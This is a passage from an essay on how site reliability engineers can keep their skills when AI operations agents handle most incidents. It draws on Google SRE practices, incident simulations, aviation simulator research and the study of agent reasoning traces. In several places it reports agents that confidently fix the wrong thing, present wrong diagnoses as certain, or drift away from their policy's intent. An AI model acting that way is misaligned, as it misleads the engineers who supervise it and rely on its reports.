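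Programmers have moved up in this way before. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular processor. Compilers now produce those instructions from more readable languages, and most programmers never look at them. Programmers lost a skill that their predecessors needed but gained the ability to write much larger programs. In a smaller example from operations, Steph Hippo recalled on Google's SRE podcast that when she was a junior, a senior colleague who had memorised the commands was amazed that she used web tools to look things up, though they got the same answer. Hippo also thinks that AI can help juniors who don't yet know the right questions to ask.

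An article published by the computing association USENIX calls SRE's usefulness as a buffer for repetitive operational work "a set of training wheels" that engineers should hurry to remove. On this view, people who defend on-call work as educational may be confusing how they happened to learn with what everyone needs to learn.

Brooker, in *What about juniors?*, accepts much of this. Junior software engineers have traditionally spent a long apprenticeship learning the craft of programming, shielded from customers and budgets. Brooker thinks automation is making that craft less valuable, so juniors should take responsibility for whole projects much earlier. They should talk to customers, understand costs and learn the science behind the systems they build. But he repeats advice he gave in 2019: "If you can, carry a pager." He still believes being responsible for a running system is the best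 way to learn to build large ones.

These positions are more compatible than they first appear. In the interview, Brooker says that closing the same ticket repeatedly has little value and that automation should do it. He wants experts to spend their time investigating unexpected failures deeply and sharing what they learn. But repetition may be how beginners learn what normal looks like, and he doesn't explain how someone without that background would investigate the unusual cases. He works for AWS on safety and policy for AI agents, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of manual work.

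### Where the comparison with compilers fails

If a programmer breaks the precise rules of a programming language, the compiler usually won't produce a program and shows her where the problem is. Agents often fail less openly. An article from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, reports on an event in Bengaluru where senior engineers described agents that confidently fixed the wrong thing. According to the article, an agent with fragmented information "plausibly fails", which is the kind of mistake that survives review. This is one person's account of a day of conversations, and he uses it to argue for a particular way of organising data. But it is consistent with Palcuie's experience of an AI that kept mistaking a broken cache for a lack of capacity.

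An agent's behaviour can also change while its policy stays the same. The CNCF article describes systems where somebody had changed the prompt on one day and the model on another, and nobody had recorded what information the agent had when it acted. Compiling the same code again with the same compiler usually gives the same result, but an engineer whose agent behaves differently this week may not know whether her policy was wrong or something else changed.

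The difference is one of degree, since older automation could also fail quietly, as the wiped database cluster shows. Google's book gives a more ordinary example. The network can fail halfway through installing a new version of a program on a cluster, leaving some machines updated and others not, although engineers tend to think an installation either works or doesn't. Most automation then stops and calls for a person, but Google adds that truly bad automation doesn't even do that.

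Good guardrails can make an agent's mistakes more like a compiler's by making them fail visibly. For example, if the agent tries to drain a group of servers and the control system detects that the remaining servers don't have enough capacity, the action fails and nobody has to spot a flaw in the agent's reasoning. This supports Google's view that designing guardrails is worth more than practising repairs. But a guardrail catches only the mistakes its designer thought of, so the designer still needs to know how the system fails.

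The bigger difference is that programmers don't have to finish a job in machine code when a compiler fails, whereas Google's AI Operator hands incidents it can't resolve back to the engineer on call. Google's engineers can move to designing policy, but as long as agents escalate incidents to them, they also need to be able to resolve incidents themselves.

### The experts who check the agents

Google's tests of its agents also depend on people who know how to respond to incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the test data into three grades. Software labels the Bronze data by rules of thumb, and human experts verify the Gold data. Software also labels the Silver data, but Google checks the reliability of those labels against the Gold ones. Because the software's labels contain errors, an agent's score on them can differ from its true accuracy, so Google keeps selecting a varied sample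 of incidents for experts to review.

Much of the expert knowledge comes from engineers on call. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests which repairs ended it, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort and produces labels from someone who has just handled the incident. But the method works less well if she only watched an agent handle the incident, and accepting a suggestion is easier than checking it.

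Poor labels could make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers, that an agent is wrong 5% of the time and the engineers who label its work catch 60% of the mistakes. The recorded error rate is 3%. If the engineers' skill declines until they catch only 20%, the recorded rate falls to 1%, and the agent seems three times as reliable as before. A company that uses the recorded rates and still believes its engineers catch 60% of mistakes would see *q* × *h* × *C* at a regional peak fall from 18 to 6. It would let the agent act alone without noticing that the engineers had lost skill.

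Google has some protection against this because AI Operator checks whether the alert has cleared, so a repair that doesn't work would usually be obvious, whatever its label. But an expert still has to recognise repairs that clear the alert and are wrong anyway, such as adding servers to compensate for a broken cache.

A defender of Google's position could reply that this needs only a few experts. Most programmers can ignore machine code because a small number of compiler engineers understand it, and a company might similarly keep a few people who investigate incidents by hand and check the agents' work. This seems reasonable for most engineers. But the specialists would still need somewhere to learn, so the company would have to deliberately preserve manual practice for them, which is close to what Papapanagiotou and colleagues advise against.

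*Being On-Call* takes nearly the opposite view from the white paper. It warns about "operational underload", where a system is so quiet, or an engineer is on call so rarely, that she loses touch with it. She can become overconfident or underconfident, and nobody discovers the gaps in her knowledge until an incident. Google's remedy was to keep teams small enough for every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. The chapter first appeared as an article in 2015, before these agents existed. If agents now resolve most incidents, an engineer could meet that standard and still have almost nothing to do on her shifts.

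### Whether hands-on experience leads to better policy

There seems to be no controlled study of whether engineers who have debugged failures by hand write better policies than those who haven't. The trial with the Trio library found that people who learned with AI did worse on debugging questions, but it didn't test supervision.

The closest evidence is a case from Google's history. Setting up services in a new cluster of machines used to be a training task for new hires, because it showed them how a service worked internally. As Google grew, the teams that ran each service wrote automation to set it up. They knew their services well, so the automation was accurate, but setup was slow because they ran the automation in their spare time. Google then had a separate team run the automation, and setup became much faster.

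The improvement didn't last. The affected systems were changing more than a thousand times a day, and the people who ran into the automation's faults no longer knew the services well enough to fix them. The automation missed new steps and failed on new settings, and after a while setting up a cluster was slow and unreliable again. Google eventually made the service teams responsible for their own automation, and the process became fast and accurate. The chapter concludes that the most functional tools are usually written by the people who use them.

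Google's example supports the idea that policy gets worse when the people who write it lose contact with the system, and that the damage can stay hidden for some time. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the service teams still had experts. Those teams had little reason to keep the automation working once another team ran it, and the other team had little reason to make it easier to maintain. Google fixed the problem by changing who was responsible, without going back to setting up clusters by hand, so close involvement with the automation may have been enough. According to the chapter, engineers who build automation also come to deeply understand the process they are automating. Today's junior engineers might learn something similar from building guardrails, although the engineers in the example often knew the manual process first.

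Brooker, writing about senior engineers and AI coding tools, says that people who don't use the tools themselves are very likely to have completely wrong opinions about them. He is describing the people he meets, not reporting a study. His claim suggests that whoever sets policy needs direct experience of the agents as well as of the system the agents repair, and a junior engineer may have more experience with the agents than a veteran.

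The older Google chapter cites Bainbridge's warning about operators who get out of practice, but adds that after enough automation, some manual actions are no longer possible because the functions that allowed them are gone. There is no point in practising those. An engineer can safely forget how to switch a database by hand if software will always do it faster. She still needs to be able to work out why a switch made an outage worse, so that she can judge how much harm a wrong action can do and when the agent should have to ask before acting.

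## Training by simulated incidents

If agents leave engineers with few real incidents to handle, their company can simulate some, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Google's engineers ran such exercises long before operations agents existed. These range from talking through an incident in a meeting room to deliberately breaking live systems. Newer training products add false measurements and role-played colleagues.

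### Talking through an outage

The simplest exercise needs only a room and someone to run it. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, another chapter from its SRE book, describes a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master prepares an outage, either a real one that newer engineers missed and older ones have forgotten, or an imaginary failure in a feature that is about to launch, so that everyone is equally unprepared. The game master picks two people to be the primary and secondary engineers on call and announces an alert. For the next 30 to 60 minutes, the pair say what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see, while the rest of the team watches.

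A session based on the slow payment system from the AWS story might go like this, with invented details. The game master announces that payments are taking more than four seconds. The primary engineer asks for a graph of the past hour, which shows a high but steady delay. She suspects a release and asks what changed today. Two releases went out, but neither involved payments. The secondary engineer asks for the same graph over a week, and the game master draws a line that began to climb two days ago. Today's releases can't have started the rise, so the engineers ask what could be filling up slowly.

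Before the engineers find out, the game master pretends to be a manager and says that shops are losing sales. The engineers decide to move all payments to another group of servers. The game master asks how busy those servers are, and the engineers realise they haven't checked. The other group is nearly full, so they move only some of the traffic, and then they find requests queueing for database connections.

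Afterwards the team reviews these decisions. The primary engineer had looked at one hour of data, but the fault was two days old. Moving all the traffic would have caused a second outage. The people watching had been guessing too, and they find out whether they would have solved the problem.

When the primary engineer makes a wrong prediction, they learn why it was wrong within the hour, instead of days later in a postmortem. This is close to the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein say intuition requires. But the quality of the feedback depends on the game master's understanding, and a game master who wrongly believes that a broken cache needs more servers will teach everyone else to believe it. Engineers also practise asking good questions but not noticing an odd signal by themselves, because a game master who describes a graph has already picked it out of hundreds.

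In the AWS story, the team's monthly exercises without agents are "uncomfortable, humbling", and the narrator considers them the most important thing the team does for operational readiness. A team can choose the scenarios for its exercises, whereas real incidents arrive at random. In the earlier example with ten equally common types of fault, an engineer who handled 12 real incidents a year met about seven types. With 12 planned exercises, she could meet all ten if she took part in every one.

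Google also teaches a class on what to do when nobody who understands a system is available, a situation that agents may make more common. In the scenario, everyone who works on Google News went on a cruise in the Bermuda Triangle 30 days ago and hasn't been heard from since, and the students must work out how the service runs so they can take it over. They trace a web request through Google's real infrastructure, diagramming it as they go. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to find another way into the system, which shows that their first assumption was too narrow. Each student then diagrams part of the system she will be on call for and presents it to a senior engineer, who sometimes discovers that his own knowledge is out of date. This gives a junior engineer some of the mental model that she would otherwise build by repairing things.

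### Breaking real systems

Google considers practice on real systems even better. A team can take one copy of a service out of live use, send it artificial traffic, and have a senior engineer introduce a memory leak or a wrong setting. New engineers then find and fix the fault with the same tools they will use on call. Nobody describes the graphs to them, so they have to notice what is odd themselves.

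Google's Search team runs a version that takes less preparation, called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Every quarter, the engineers discuss which measurements might change as they damage a group of servers. They each predict how the system will react and explain why. Then they damage the servers and compare the results with their predictions. They regularly find new bugs this way, because the system doesn't always cope as well as they expect. Senior engineers can therefore discover their own mistakes as well as juniors', unlike in the role-playing game. The engineers also practise predicting the effect of a change, which they have to do before approving an agent's repair.

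The largest exercise of this kind is Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), which site reliability engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as an annual, company-wide event that lasts several days. The organisers break live systems and forbid key experts and leaders from helping.

One year the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but they couldn't because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. Losing the data centre also broke login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Many engineers gave up and went to dinner at the same time, which overwhelmed the cafés.

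Few people could have learned about these dependencies from a routine incident or a conversation. But DiRT takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue. To limit the damage, a technical team reviews each test beforehand and requires a plan for reversing it. Services don't take part if engineers already know they would fail, and experts in a command centre watch every test and can stop it. An annual event also gives any one engineer very little practice, so DiRT is better at finding a company's weaknesses than at training its people.

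Google's training chapter is sceptical of learning from real incidents without preparation, the kind of learning that the AWS narrator worries about losing. It describes a fictional newcomer who has to handle every incoming ticket and whose manager tells him that one day it will all click. Google calls this "trial by fire" and says that it alienates capable engineers and uses practice to teach things they should learn by reasoning. The same chapter says that exercises can never fully prepare someone to be on call and that real outages always teach more. These views are compatible if real incidents teach most to people who have already prepared for them. Simulation may then be a better replacement for the confused early part of learning on the job than for the rest.

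### Simulators with false data

A full simulator lets engineers use realistic tools without risking a real service. Kalache describes one that his employer, Rootly, offers with Uptime Labs. The engineer takes charge of an outage at an imaginary online shop, investigates it with monitoring tools, and uses workplace chat to deal with the chief executive and customer support, who are played by language models. Kalache says the simulation feels real, but he has a commercial interest in it and doesn't report whether its users handled later incidents better.

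He also mentions an earlier, lower-tech attempt. When he ran a software engineering school, Dropbox told him that the graduates it had hired were too inexperienced at troubleshooting, so he gave students broken systems to diagnose and repair. He doesn't say whether Dropbox noticed a difference. Its complaint suggests that juniors lacked this skill even before agents could do this work.

A company could also write a simulation of its own service, with servers, queues and caches that produce artificial measurements. An instructor could then make a security certificate expire or start a slow leak that triggers an alert four hours later. Because the software calculates everything that happens in the simulation, the instructor can know the true cause of each failure, whereas engineers sometimes never agree on the cause of a real one. Such simulations have been proposed mainly for training AI agents,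 but people could practise on them too.

The model would contain only the connections its builders knew about. A model of the Google database cluster that an automated process wiped would probably have left out the unused first disk, because nobody realised it mattered. Engineers would also have to keep updating the model, because a software service changes every week, whereas the physics of flight stays the same. In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026), the incident-response company PagerDuty acknowledges that the industry has nothing as good as a flight simulator yet. Bird adds that the failures left for people to handle change whenever an agent improves, which makes it hard to know what to rehearse. PagerDuty sells tools for recording incidents and calls them the beginning of such a simulator, so the admission also helps to advertise its products.

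Still, software incidents are easier to simulate realistically than flight. An engineer sees a real incident only through screens, so a simulator can show her exactly what she would see, whereas a flight simulator can't fully reproduce the forces a pilot feels.

### How much practice carries over

Google's chapter recommends these exercises without comparing engineers who did them with engineers who didn't. A Google engineer's account of a first incident, published by Google Cloud, shows why the exercises' effect is hard to isolate. Before taking a primary on-call shift, the engineer had attended weekly Wheel of Misfortune sessions, but had also done a week of general training, worked on projects, shadowed other engineers on call and served as the secondary on-call engineer, any of which could have helped.

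Aviation researchers can measure transfer more directly, because they can count how many hours of real flying a student needs before passing a test. They use the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (flying time needed without the simulator − flying time needed with it) ÷ time in the simulator

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple simulator. Students with no simulator time needed an average of 45.42 hours of flying to pass, and those with three hours needed 40.26. Each of those three simulator hours therefore replaced an average of 1.72 hours in the air, perhaps because an instructor can stop and repeat an exercise immediately in a simulator.

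| Simulator hours | Average flying hours | Hours saved per simulator hour, overall | Hours saved per simulator hour since the row above | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The last column uses Povenmire and Roscoe's prices of $22 for an hour of flying and $16 for an hour in the simulator, both including the instructor. Compared with no simulation, three hours made the course cheaper and 11 hours made it slightly more expensive. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that the simulator stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours. The overall ratio partly hides this, because it was still fairly high at 0.68 even though the last four simulator hours had saved only 0.17 flying hours each.

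These averages include only the 46 students who passed. In the group with 11 simulator hours, 7 of 17 students failed, compared with 1 of 14 in the group with three hours. The differences in pass rates could easily be due to chance, but if weaker students dropped out of some groups more than others, the apparent savings are partly due to that rather than to the simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's scores reached a fixed standard, a measure that depended less on when tests were scheduled. The savings were almost the same size, but students varied so much that the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.29).

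Transfer also depends on how people use a simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe had tested the same model in 1969, when 11 hours in it saved 11.0 hours of flying by the standard they used then. In their second experiment, 11 hours saved 7.2. The difference could be due to chance, but they noticed that the instructors had been enthusiastic when the machines were new and had since lost patience as the machines kept breaking down. A company whose engineers regard monthly exercises as a chore might see a similar decline.

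Ortiz, in *Transfer of Learning Effectiveness*, found that even a computer-based trainer helped. Thirty students who practised a manoeuvre on the trainer took an average of 12 minutes to complete it in an aircraft, compared with 20 minutes for 30 students who went straight to the aircraft. Ortiz gives the transfer as 48%, but the 8 minutes saved are 40% of 20. The figure is probably a transfer effectiveness ratio of 0.48, the time saved in the aircraft divided by the time on the trainer, which would mean the students practised on the trainer for about 17 minutes.

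A company could calculate the same ratio for incidents, but a simulator with a low ratio can still be worth using when real incidents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new engineer needs to handle 30 real incidents before she can be on call alone, and that 10 simulated ones reduce this to 24. The ratio is 0.6, which a flying school with Povenmire and Roscoe's prices would reject. But if agents leave her only three incidents a year, needing six fewer saves her two years. Even a ratio of 0.1 would save her four months.

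The same scarcity makes the ratio hard to measure. Measuring it requires a comparison group that learns from real incidents alone, and at three incidents a year that group would take ten years to reach 30. A company that wants to know how well its simulations work should therefore test them while people still handle most of its incidents. It would also need a clear standard for when an engineer is ready. Povenmire and Roscoe's students had to perform ten manoeuvres, and instructors recorded how far the students strayed from the correct speed, height or heading. An on-call test might record correct diagnoses, the time from detection to mitigation, and repairs that would have made the incident worse.

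### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

Practising a particular emergency can prepare people very well for it. Ranaudo (2018), in *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, describes taking off in a NASA aircraft with 17 passengers in 1983. The right engine began to surge just as the aircraft entered cloud. He had practised this emergency in simulators for years. Reacting almost automatically, he shut down the engine and landed safely.

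Habits can also transfer badly. Ranaudo had flown more than 1,200 hours as an instructor in a fast jet when he first tried to take off in an old propeller-driven transport. The habits he had learned in the jet were wrong for the slower aircraft, and he swerved across the runway until his instructor took over. An engineer could learn bad habits from a simulator in which restarting a database takes a few seconds and never makes anything worse.

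Ranaudo also reports research by NASA and the aerospace company Calspan on recovering from sudden loss of control. Half of the pilots trained first in a ground simulator, and the other half in a real Learjet whose computers made it behave like a different aircraft. Those who started on the ground did better when they first met the emergencies in the air. But ground training alone didn't bring them to a satisfactory standard, while pilots who trained in the Learjet learned to recognise the signs and recover. The ground simulator couldn't produce realistic motion, which was one of the cues pilots needed. Google says much the same about its own exercises, which help people prepare but don't prepare them fully.

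An emergency that the pilot hasn't rehearsed is a harder test. Researchers in the Netherlands had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated aircraft that most of them didn't know well. Ten practised the failures in blocks and knew in advance what would go wrong. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with different winds and timing, and at first knew only that something would fail.

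All 20 pilots then flew a test in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to realise that at low speed the remaining controls could not counteract the uneven thrust. Nine of the ten who had varied, unpredictable practice landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four lost control in the air. During practice, the varied-practice group had generally been slower to identify the failures, as Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties predicts. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly practice went would therefore have chosen the less effective one.

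The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, in which the speed display slowly drifted from the true speed. The two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small and the test came straight after practice, so the size of the benefit is uncertain and its duration is unknown. The test was also run in a simulator, so it shows transfer to a new situation but not to real flying.

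This suggests that incident exercises should vary the cause behind the same symptom. In one session, requests might double because a cache has failed; in another, because demand has risen; and in a third, because customers' software is retrying requests to an overloaded service. An engineer who meets all three has to look for evidence that distinguishes them, whereas she could guess the cause if every exercise that month were about caches.

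A team will also need scenarios for each of the main ways its system can fail, since practice with overloaded servers may not help anyone recognise a false measurement. An executable model would make the scenarios easy to vary. For example, five causes, four traffic patterns and three choices of missing measurement can be combined into 60 scenarios. However, the pilots in the experiment already knew how to fly, so a beginner might do better to see a few simple faults clearly before the instructor mixes them.

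### What US airlines have to practise

US law now requires airlines to train pilots in simulators for situations outside normal flight. In 2009 a captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, and his plane crashed in Clarence Center, New York, killing 50 people. According to Ranaudo, a law passed afterwards directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require airlines to provide simulator training in stalls and loss of control by March 2019.

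The FAA's slide set *Academic Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* summarises the rule. Pilots must practise flying by hand in separate exercises: at very low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and on an instrument departure and arrival. They must also recover from loss of control and from a bounced landing, and experience a full stall with an instructor. They repeat the bounced-landing recovery every three years and the other exercises every two. Pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues faced a similar loss of reliable airspeed readings.

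Kalache says that US captains must also complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, including emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. His account is second-hand and comes from an article arguing for incident simulators. Airlines have to rehearse standard emergencies often and also practise the skills that automation leaves unused.

The rule also limits what airlines may teach in each simulator. They must use a simulator that meets at least the FAA's Level C standard. Ranaudo says that test pilots who have stalled the real aircraft or a similar one must check how the simulator behaves, and that a simulator without the required changes may be used only to teach the approach to a stall. A software company could adopt the same principle. If its model has never reproduced a real metastable failure, engineers can use it to practise noticing the early signs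 but shouldn't use it to draw conclusions about how the system would recover.

### Exercises with an agent in the room

Exercises without agents prepare an engineer to take over when an agent stops without an answer, but not for the trickier case in which it presents a wrong answer as certain. Research in InfoQ's report found that an incorrect diagnosis can leave people worse off than none, so some exercises should include an agent's diagnosis without telling the engineer whether it is correct.

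It is difficult to choose how often the agent should be wrong in the exercises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer rejects 80% of incorrect diagnoses and 20% of correct ones. If the agent is wrong in half the exercises, 80% of her rejections are justified. If the real agent is wrong 5% of the time, she will correctly reject 4 of every 100 diagnoses and wrongly reject 19, so only 17% of her rejections are justified. She learned to doubt the agent in exercises where doubt was usually justified. But if the exercises match the real error rate, she will meet one mistake in every 20 sessions, which is less than one a year if sessions are monthly. A team could use frequent mistakes to teach people what to check, tell them that the rate is artificial, and then measure their judgement in a longer series of quick cases at the real rate.

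### Practising policy

Most of these exercises train people to respond to an incident, while the AWS narrator's question is about setting policy. Google's earthquake exercise shows that a simulation can test policy too. A system for approving internal business decisions kept working during the exercise, but nobody could use it because all the essential approvers were at the disconnected headquarters, and only they could change the approval requirements. Staff elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the simulated disaster had disabled.

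In another test, a data centre had to buy diesel without its usual approvers. The company had a documented emergency spending process, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. The rules for operations agents can fail in the same ways. For example, a policy that makes an agent ask a person before it moves traffic between regions is sensible unless that person is in the region that has failed.

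An engineer could practise writing such rules in an executable model. In the earlier example, an agent cut costs until the service couldn't survive the loss of one server. When one failed, the remaining three each received 102 requests a second but could process only 100. After ten minutes, each would have about 1,200 requests waiting, and a new request would take about 12 seconds. In a model, the engineer could see this happen a minute after writing the policy, add a rule about spare capacity, and try again, whereas learning the same thing from a real service might take months.

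She might also learn only to patch her policy for the scenarios she has seen, so a fair test would use new ones. Suppose two engineers revise their policies until both pass ten practice scenarios. If one then passes nine out of ten new scenarios and the other passes four, the engineer who passed four has learned more about the practice scenarios than about the system.

This kind of test could address the AWS narrator's question. A company could randomly assign junior engineers to two groups with the same total training time. One group would spend all of it writing policies in the model, and the other would spend half of it diagnosing simulated failures by hand. Both would then write policies for an unfamiliar service, and the company would compare how well those policies handled failures that neither group had seen. If hands-on diagnosis has as large an effect on policy as learning without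 AI had on the quiz in the Trio trial, about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the group that only wrote policies did just as well, the case for making every engineer debug by hand would be much weaker.

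## Training by studying the reasoning traces of agents

Operations agents record real incidents as they work, so teams don't have to write these the way they write simulated ones. In the earlier example with invented numbers, agents resolved 57 of the 60 incidents that an engineer used to handle each year. At one reasoning trace per incident, a team of ten would collect 570 a year, most of them about the routine faults that beginners no longer get to handle. The AWS narrator's team uses traces like these to train its juniors.

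### What a trace contains and how teams use it

A reasoning trace includes the agent's tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to search a log or restart a server. Google shows AI Operator's steps on one screen. AI Operator might process logs in one step and inspect jobs that depend on the failing one in another. It can also delegate work to specialised sub-agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every agent to record the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and how confident it was.

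An engineer who spent two years building diagnostic agents describes a more elaborate record in LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026). The record is a graph that links hypotheses to evidence and causes to effects. It grows with each round of the investigation and keeps the paths the agent abandoned. Those paths may be the most useful part for a junior engineer, because a finished diagnosis doesn't show them. She can see, for example, that the agent first suspected a release and which measurement ruled it out.

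Traces omit some of what happens in an incident. The same engineer recalls an overnight outage whose cause was obvious within 20 minutes, though the team took another three hours to agree on it. A director, the most senior person on the call, had diverted attention to the network team, and nobody wanted to challenge the director at 3 a.m. A junior engineer who learned only from traces would know how to find the database change that caused the outage, but not how to persuade the director.

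In the AWS story, the team spends about a third of its time on behaviour reviews, in which engineers read traces much as they used to read code. They ask why an agent added more servers instead of larger ones, and whether that decision was the best one or only acceptable. The reviews are meant to catch drift, where an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the policy's intent without triggering an alert.

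The team also holds postmortems on agents' mistakes. In one, an agent had predicted a surge in traffic but gave too little weight to a simultaneous rise in another service. This pattern had appeared only twice in its training history. The engineers added training data and changed the weighting. The narrator compares the session to coaching a talented but inexperienced engineer.

These reviews are fictional, but LeadDev describes a similar real use. Before letting an agent make changes, a team can audit the agent's past investigations to see whether it followed productive leads, recognised dead ends and worked out how the systems depend on one another. Google already uses a language model to critique AI Operator's mistakes, which helps the agent, but a junior engineer might learn a good deal from writing the critiques herself.

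### Why traces might teach

A trace of a successful investigation resembles a worked example, which is a problem shown with each step of its solution. A beginner who doesn't have to find the steps can concentrate on why each one follows from the last.

Much of the benefit seems to come from explaining the steps to oneself. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) summarises research on algebra tutoring software in which students understood the ideas and procedures better when they explained worked examples. It also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain the material produced moderate gains. Learners' own explanations sometimes worked better than those in the teaching materials.

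The same review describes a framework called ICAP, which ranks ways of studying as passive, active, constructive and interactive, with deeper learning possible at each stage. Reading a trace from top to bottom would be passive, and marking the evidence that ruled out a hypothesis would be active. Explaining why the agent checked the database first would be constructive, and defending that explanation to a colleague would be interactive. Juniors could therefore learn much more from the behaviour reviews in the AWS story if they join in the debate than if they only listen to the seniors.

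Flawed traces could be useful too. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose cloud failures, lists mistakes such as claiming a cause without evidence, putting events in the wrong order, and anchoring (sticking too closely to an early idea). An instructor could give juniors a trace with one of these mistakes and ask them to find it. Students in the Seoul interviews said they had never seen what bad work looks like, and this exercise would show them. It is also close to what juniors will do when they supervise an agent. But the instructor has to reveal the mistake afterwards, or some juniors will probably learn the wrong diagnosis.

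### Why reading may not be enough

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI's advice while using it. Participants in three online experiments chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Each fact came up three times, first in a test, then with some form of help or feedback, and finally in a test of whether participants had learned it. The AI was simulated and always right.

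The table shows learning as a share of the possible improvement, so 0.30 means people gained about 30% of what they could still have gained. Each experiment compared the AI with two kinds of feedback that people received after answering alone.

| How the AI helped | People | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only whether they were right | Learning when told whether they were right, and why |
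|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an answer and explained it before they chose | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommended and explained after they chose, and let them revise | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Gave only the explanation and let them decide | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than when they were told only whether they were right. An engineer who reads a trace with the diagnosis attached is in much the same position.

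Guessing first doesn't seem to be enough to make reading active. The people in the second row guessed first and still didn't learn more, possibly because they never found out whether they were right. Those in the last column also answered first, but they then got a verdict and the same kind of explanation, and they learned much more. Gajos and Mamykina mention other possible reasons, including that people may read feedback on their own answer more carefully than an optional suggestion from an AI.

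The result in the third row suggests hiding the agent's conclusion and showing juniors only the evidence. A replication got the same result. However, people who enjoy hard thinking learned more from this method (0.39) than people who don't (0.26), so the juniors who most need help may benefit least. The studies also used short quizzes about simple facts and gave the final test in the same session. Engineers who will soon be on call have more reason than these participants to think about what they read.

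Newer research also finds that explanations aren't enough by themselves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared the joint performance of people and AI with that of whichever did better alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people also learned the outcomes of their decisions, and with worse results when they didn't. In one trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 95 students with no background in construction engineering reviewed material on the subject. Those who followed a structured method for questioning an AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test taken without the AI than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used the AI without the method scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group.

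A fluent explanation can also make readers overestimate their understanding. Someone who finds each step of a diagnosis obvious may conclude that she could have made the diagnosis herself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, cite experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface for finding errors in agents' work raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In a trial with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested.

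Many people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested participants' attention with an instruction hidden in an AI's explanation, and 87% of those shown it failed the test. The paper acknowledges that the instruction was hidden too well. The AI had also agreed with the participants' first choice, which was correct, so they had little reason to read on. Most traces of routine incidents will likewise give a correct diagnosis that the reader already finds plausible.

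Raw traces are hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated raw traces from the DeepSeek R1 model worse than summaries of them when asked whether the reasoning had any major gaps. Instructors will usually have to shorten a trace before it is useful to beginners.

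### Kalache's objection

Kalache discusses using an agent as a trainer by asking it to explain its steps, the signals it examined and the evidence for its diagnosis. He thinks people might pick up a few things this way, but he compares it to watching Serena Williams and says people learn tennis only by playing it.

The tennis comparison slightly understates the value of traces, because a tennis player who knows where the ball should go still has to hit it there, while an engineer who knows which query to run can type it easily. Chess is probably a closer comparison. Gajos and Mamykina mention a project in which chess players learned from an AI's recommendations when the explanations included carefully chosen knowledge of the game, though they add that chess players tend to be thinking hard already.

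Kalache is right about ordinary reading, because the agent has already decided what to look at next. An exercise can give that decision back to the learner by hiding each step until she has written down her own. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites several similar methods from software research, which make people work on a problem before they see the AI's code or test their understanding before they continue. It objects that these methods interrupt every interaction. A team could avoid this by studying a few traces from past incidents each month, when no customer is waiting.

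### An exercise in prediction and comparison

In this invented case, the learner gets an alert at 14:10 that the 99th percentile of latency on a shop's search pages has risen from 180 to 900 milliseconds. She has to write down a hypothesis, her next query, and the result she would expect if the hypothesis were wrong. Then she sees the result of her query and uncovers the agent's next step.

| What the learner knows | What she commits to | What the agent did |
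|---|---|---|
| Search pages became slow at 14:10 | A release caused it. List recent changes | Listed recent changes |
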